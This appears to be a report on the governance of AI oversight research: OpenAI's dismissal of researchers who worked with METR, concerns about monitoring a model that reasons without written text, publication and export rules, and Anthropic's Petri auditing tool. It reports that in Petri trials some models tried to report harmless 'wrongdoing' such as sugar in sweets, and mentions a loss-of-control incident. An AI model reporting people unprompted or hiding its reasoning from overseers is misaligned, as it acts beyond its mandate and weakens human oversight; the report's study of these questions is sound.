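Korbak coordinated OpenAI's work with METR. He says the company told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He adds that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

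Wang's account is different. She says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal it had investigated and confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The researchers disputed this in an open letter. The company's research leaders then accused them of a significant breach of trust and said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

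The researchers suspect another motive. They had been urging the industry to preserve people's ability to monitor what AI models are thinking. Today's models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, can do more of its thinking without writing anything, partly because it passes information through some of its layers more than once before producing each token. The Information reported on this in September. The researchers say there were rumours inside OpenAI that they had tipped off the publication, and they deny doing so. Korbak believes the company fired him for raising concerns about monitoring.

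Parts of both accounts could be true. The conversations that Korbak and Balesni regard as part of their work may be the same ones OpenAI regards as mishandling, in which case the dispute is about what they had permission to say. The public evidence can't settle this, because OpenAI has stated its conclusion but not the acts it is based on, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. If OpenAI had published rules on what staff may tell an assessor, outsiders could at least check both accounts against them.

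In November, all three criticised the embedded assessments, saying the arrangements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. Balesni recalled that, in his last week, auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them much more. thezvi worries that the dismissals will discourage other employees from speaking frankly to assessors. OpenAI says employees have nothing to worry about and that it forgives honest mistakes. But an employee who has watched a colleague lose his job after talking to METR may say less, whatever the real reason for the dismissal.

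### What outside rules require

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, published six recommendations for responsible publication in 2021, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It asked researchers mainly to include more information in their papers about the work and the harm it could lead to. It asked research leaders to review possible consequences earlier in a project and to commend researchers who identify bad ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider those consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for judging risky papers.

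The separate process would give someone outside the company a real say, but its reach is limited. Anthropic posts its main interpretability papers on its own website without conference review, and a company can put software online without any review. Conferences have also struggled to sustain the weaker recommendations. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required a broader-impact statement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the next year.

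#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act generally places fewer obligations on those who release openly. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's prohibitions or need to carry transparency notices. A company that openly releases a general-purpose model, with its parameters and information about its architecture, is also exempt from some documentation duties, but it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This second exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

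Ordinary interpretability code should be easy to release under these rules. A natural language autoencoder is a less clear case because its verbalizer is a retrained copy of a language model, and someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on duties as its provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

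Anthropic's components for Gemma-3-27B come nowhere near that. A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Google trained the model on 14 trillion tokens, so this gives:

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The reinforcement learning for the autoencoder took 576 processor-hours. Even at 10¹⁵ operations a second per processor, close to the theoretical maximum, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.1% of the original training. The warm start would add to this, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger than the reinforcement learning to reach a third of the original training.

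#### US export rules

US export controls are also less strict for open releases. The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most published software and technology, though some encryption software is an exception. Software or technology counts as published if people can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, for instance from a public website. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models but not published ones. The next administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

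Private sharing has no such exemption. If a technology is on the control list, giving it to a foreign colleague can count as an export even when both people are in the United States. Most interpretability software probably needs no licence for most countries. Still, a closed international community of the kind Soares proposed would have to check whether it needed one, while someone who posted the same code publicly usually would not. The law therefore slightly favours public release over sharing with a chosen group.

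#### Whether any law requires release

Neither set of rules requires a laboratory to publish an interpretability finding or tool. The AI Act does require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and document the results, but that documentation goes to regulators, who must protect trade secrets.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. If a company relied on interpretability for that assessment, some of the findings could appear in the summary. The company can redact trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. METR and Redwood could not say even that much about redactions after their summer pilot.

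The law also protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not cover conversations with outside research groups, so an employee in Korbak's position, whose job includes talking to such a group, depends largely on the company's own rules.

Lawsuits could make more information public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Each side in a lawsuit can normally demand documents from the other, which might include internal research, although judges often seal trade secrets.

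### Petri and independent stewardship

Laboratories can also give up some control voluntarily. For example, Anthropic released the auditing tool Petri in October 2025 and later transferred it to another organisation.

Petri tests how a model behaves without looking at its activations, so it is not an interpretability tool. A researcher writes a short description of a situation. One AI model, the auditor, then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools the scenario needs. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for problems such as deception or flattery. In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 of these descriptions on 14 leading models. Some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as a company putting sugar in its sweets.

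Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 performed best in that trial. The result may well be right, but Anthropic chose the scenarios and scoring categories, so a competitor could reasonably ask whether they happened to suit Claude. If an organisation that doesn't sell a model runs the tool instead, it decides which scenarios to add, how to score them and which suggested changes to accept. Rivals then have less reason to distrust the results and more reason to contribute. Meta did something similar in 2022 when it moved PyTorch to a foundation whose board includes several competing companies.

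The transfer changed little about access, because Petri was already open source and anyone could copy and modify it. New ownership does not guarantee independence, since the new steward needs money and may find it hard to criticise a company that supports it. But the transfer does make Petri less dependent on one employer's priorities, as the move to Decode Research did for circuit-tracer.

Petri is especially well suited to an independent owner because it needs only the text that a model produces. Its new owner can test Claude, GPT or Gemini through the same interface that customers use, but a new owner of Anthropic's internal interpretability software would still need the company's permission to use it on Claude.
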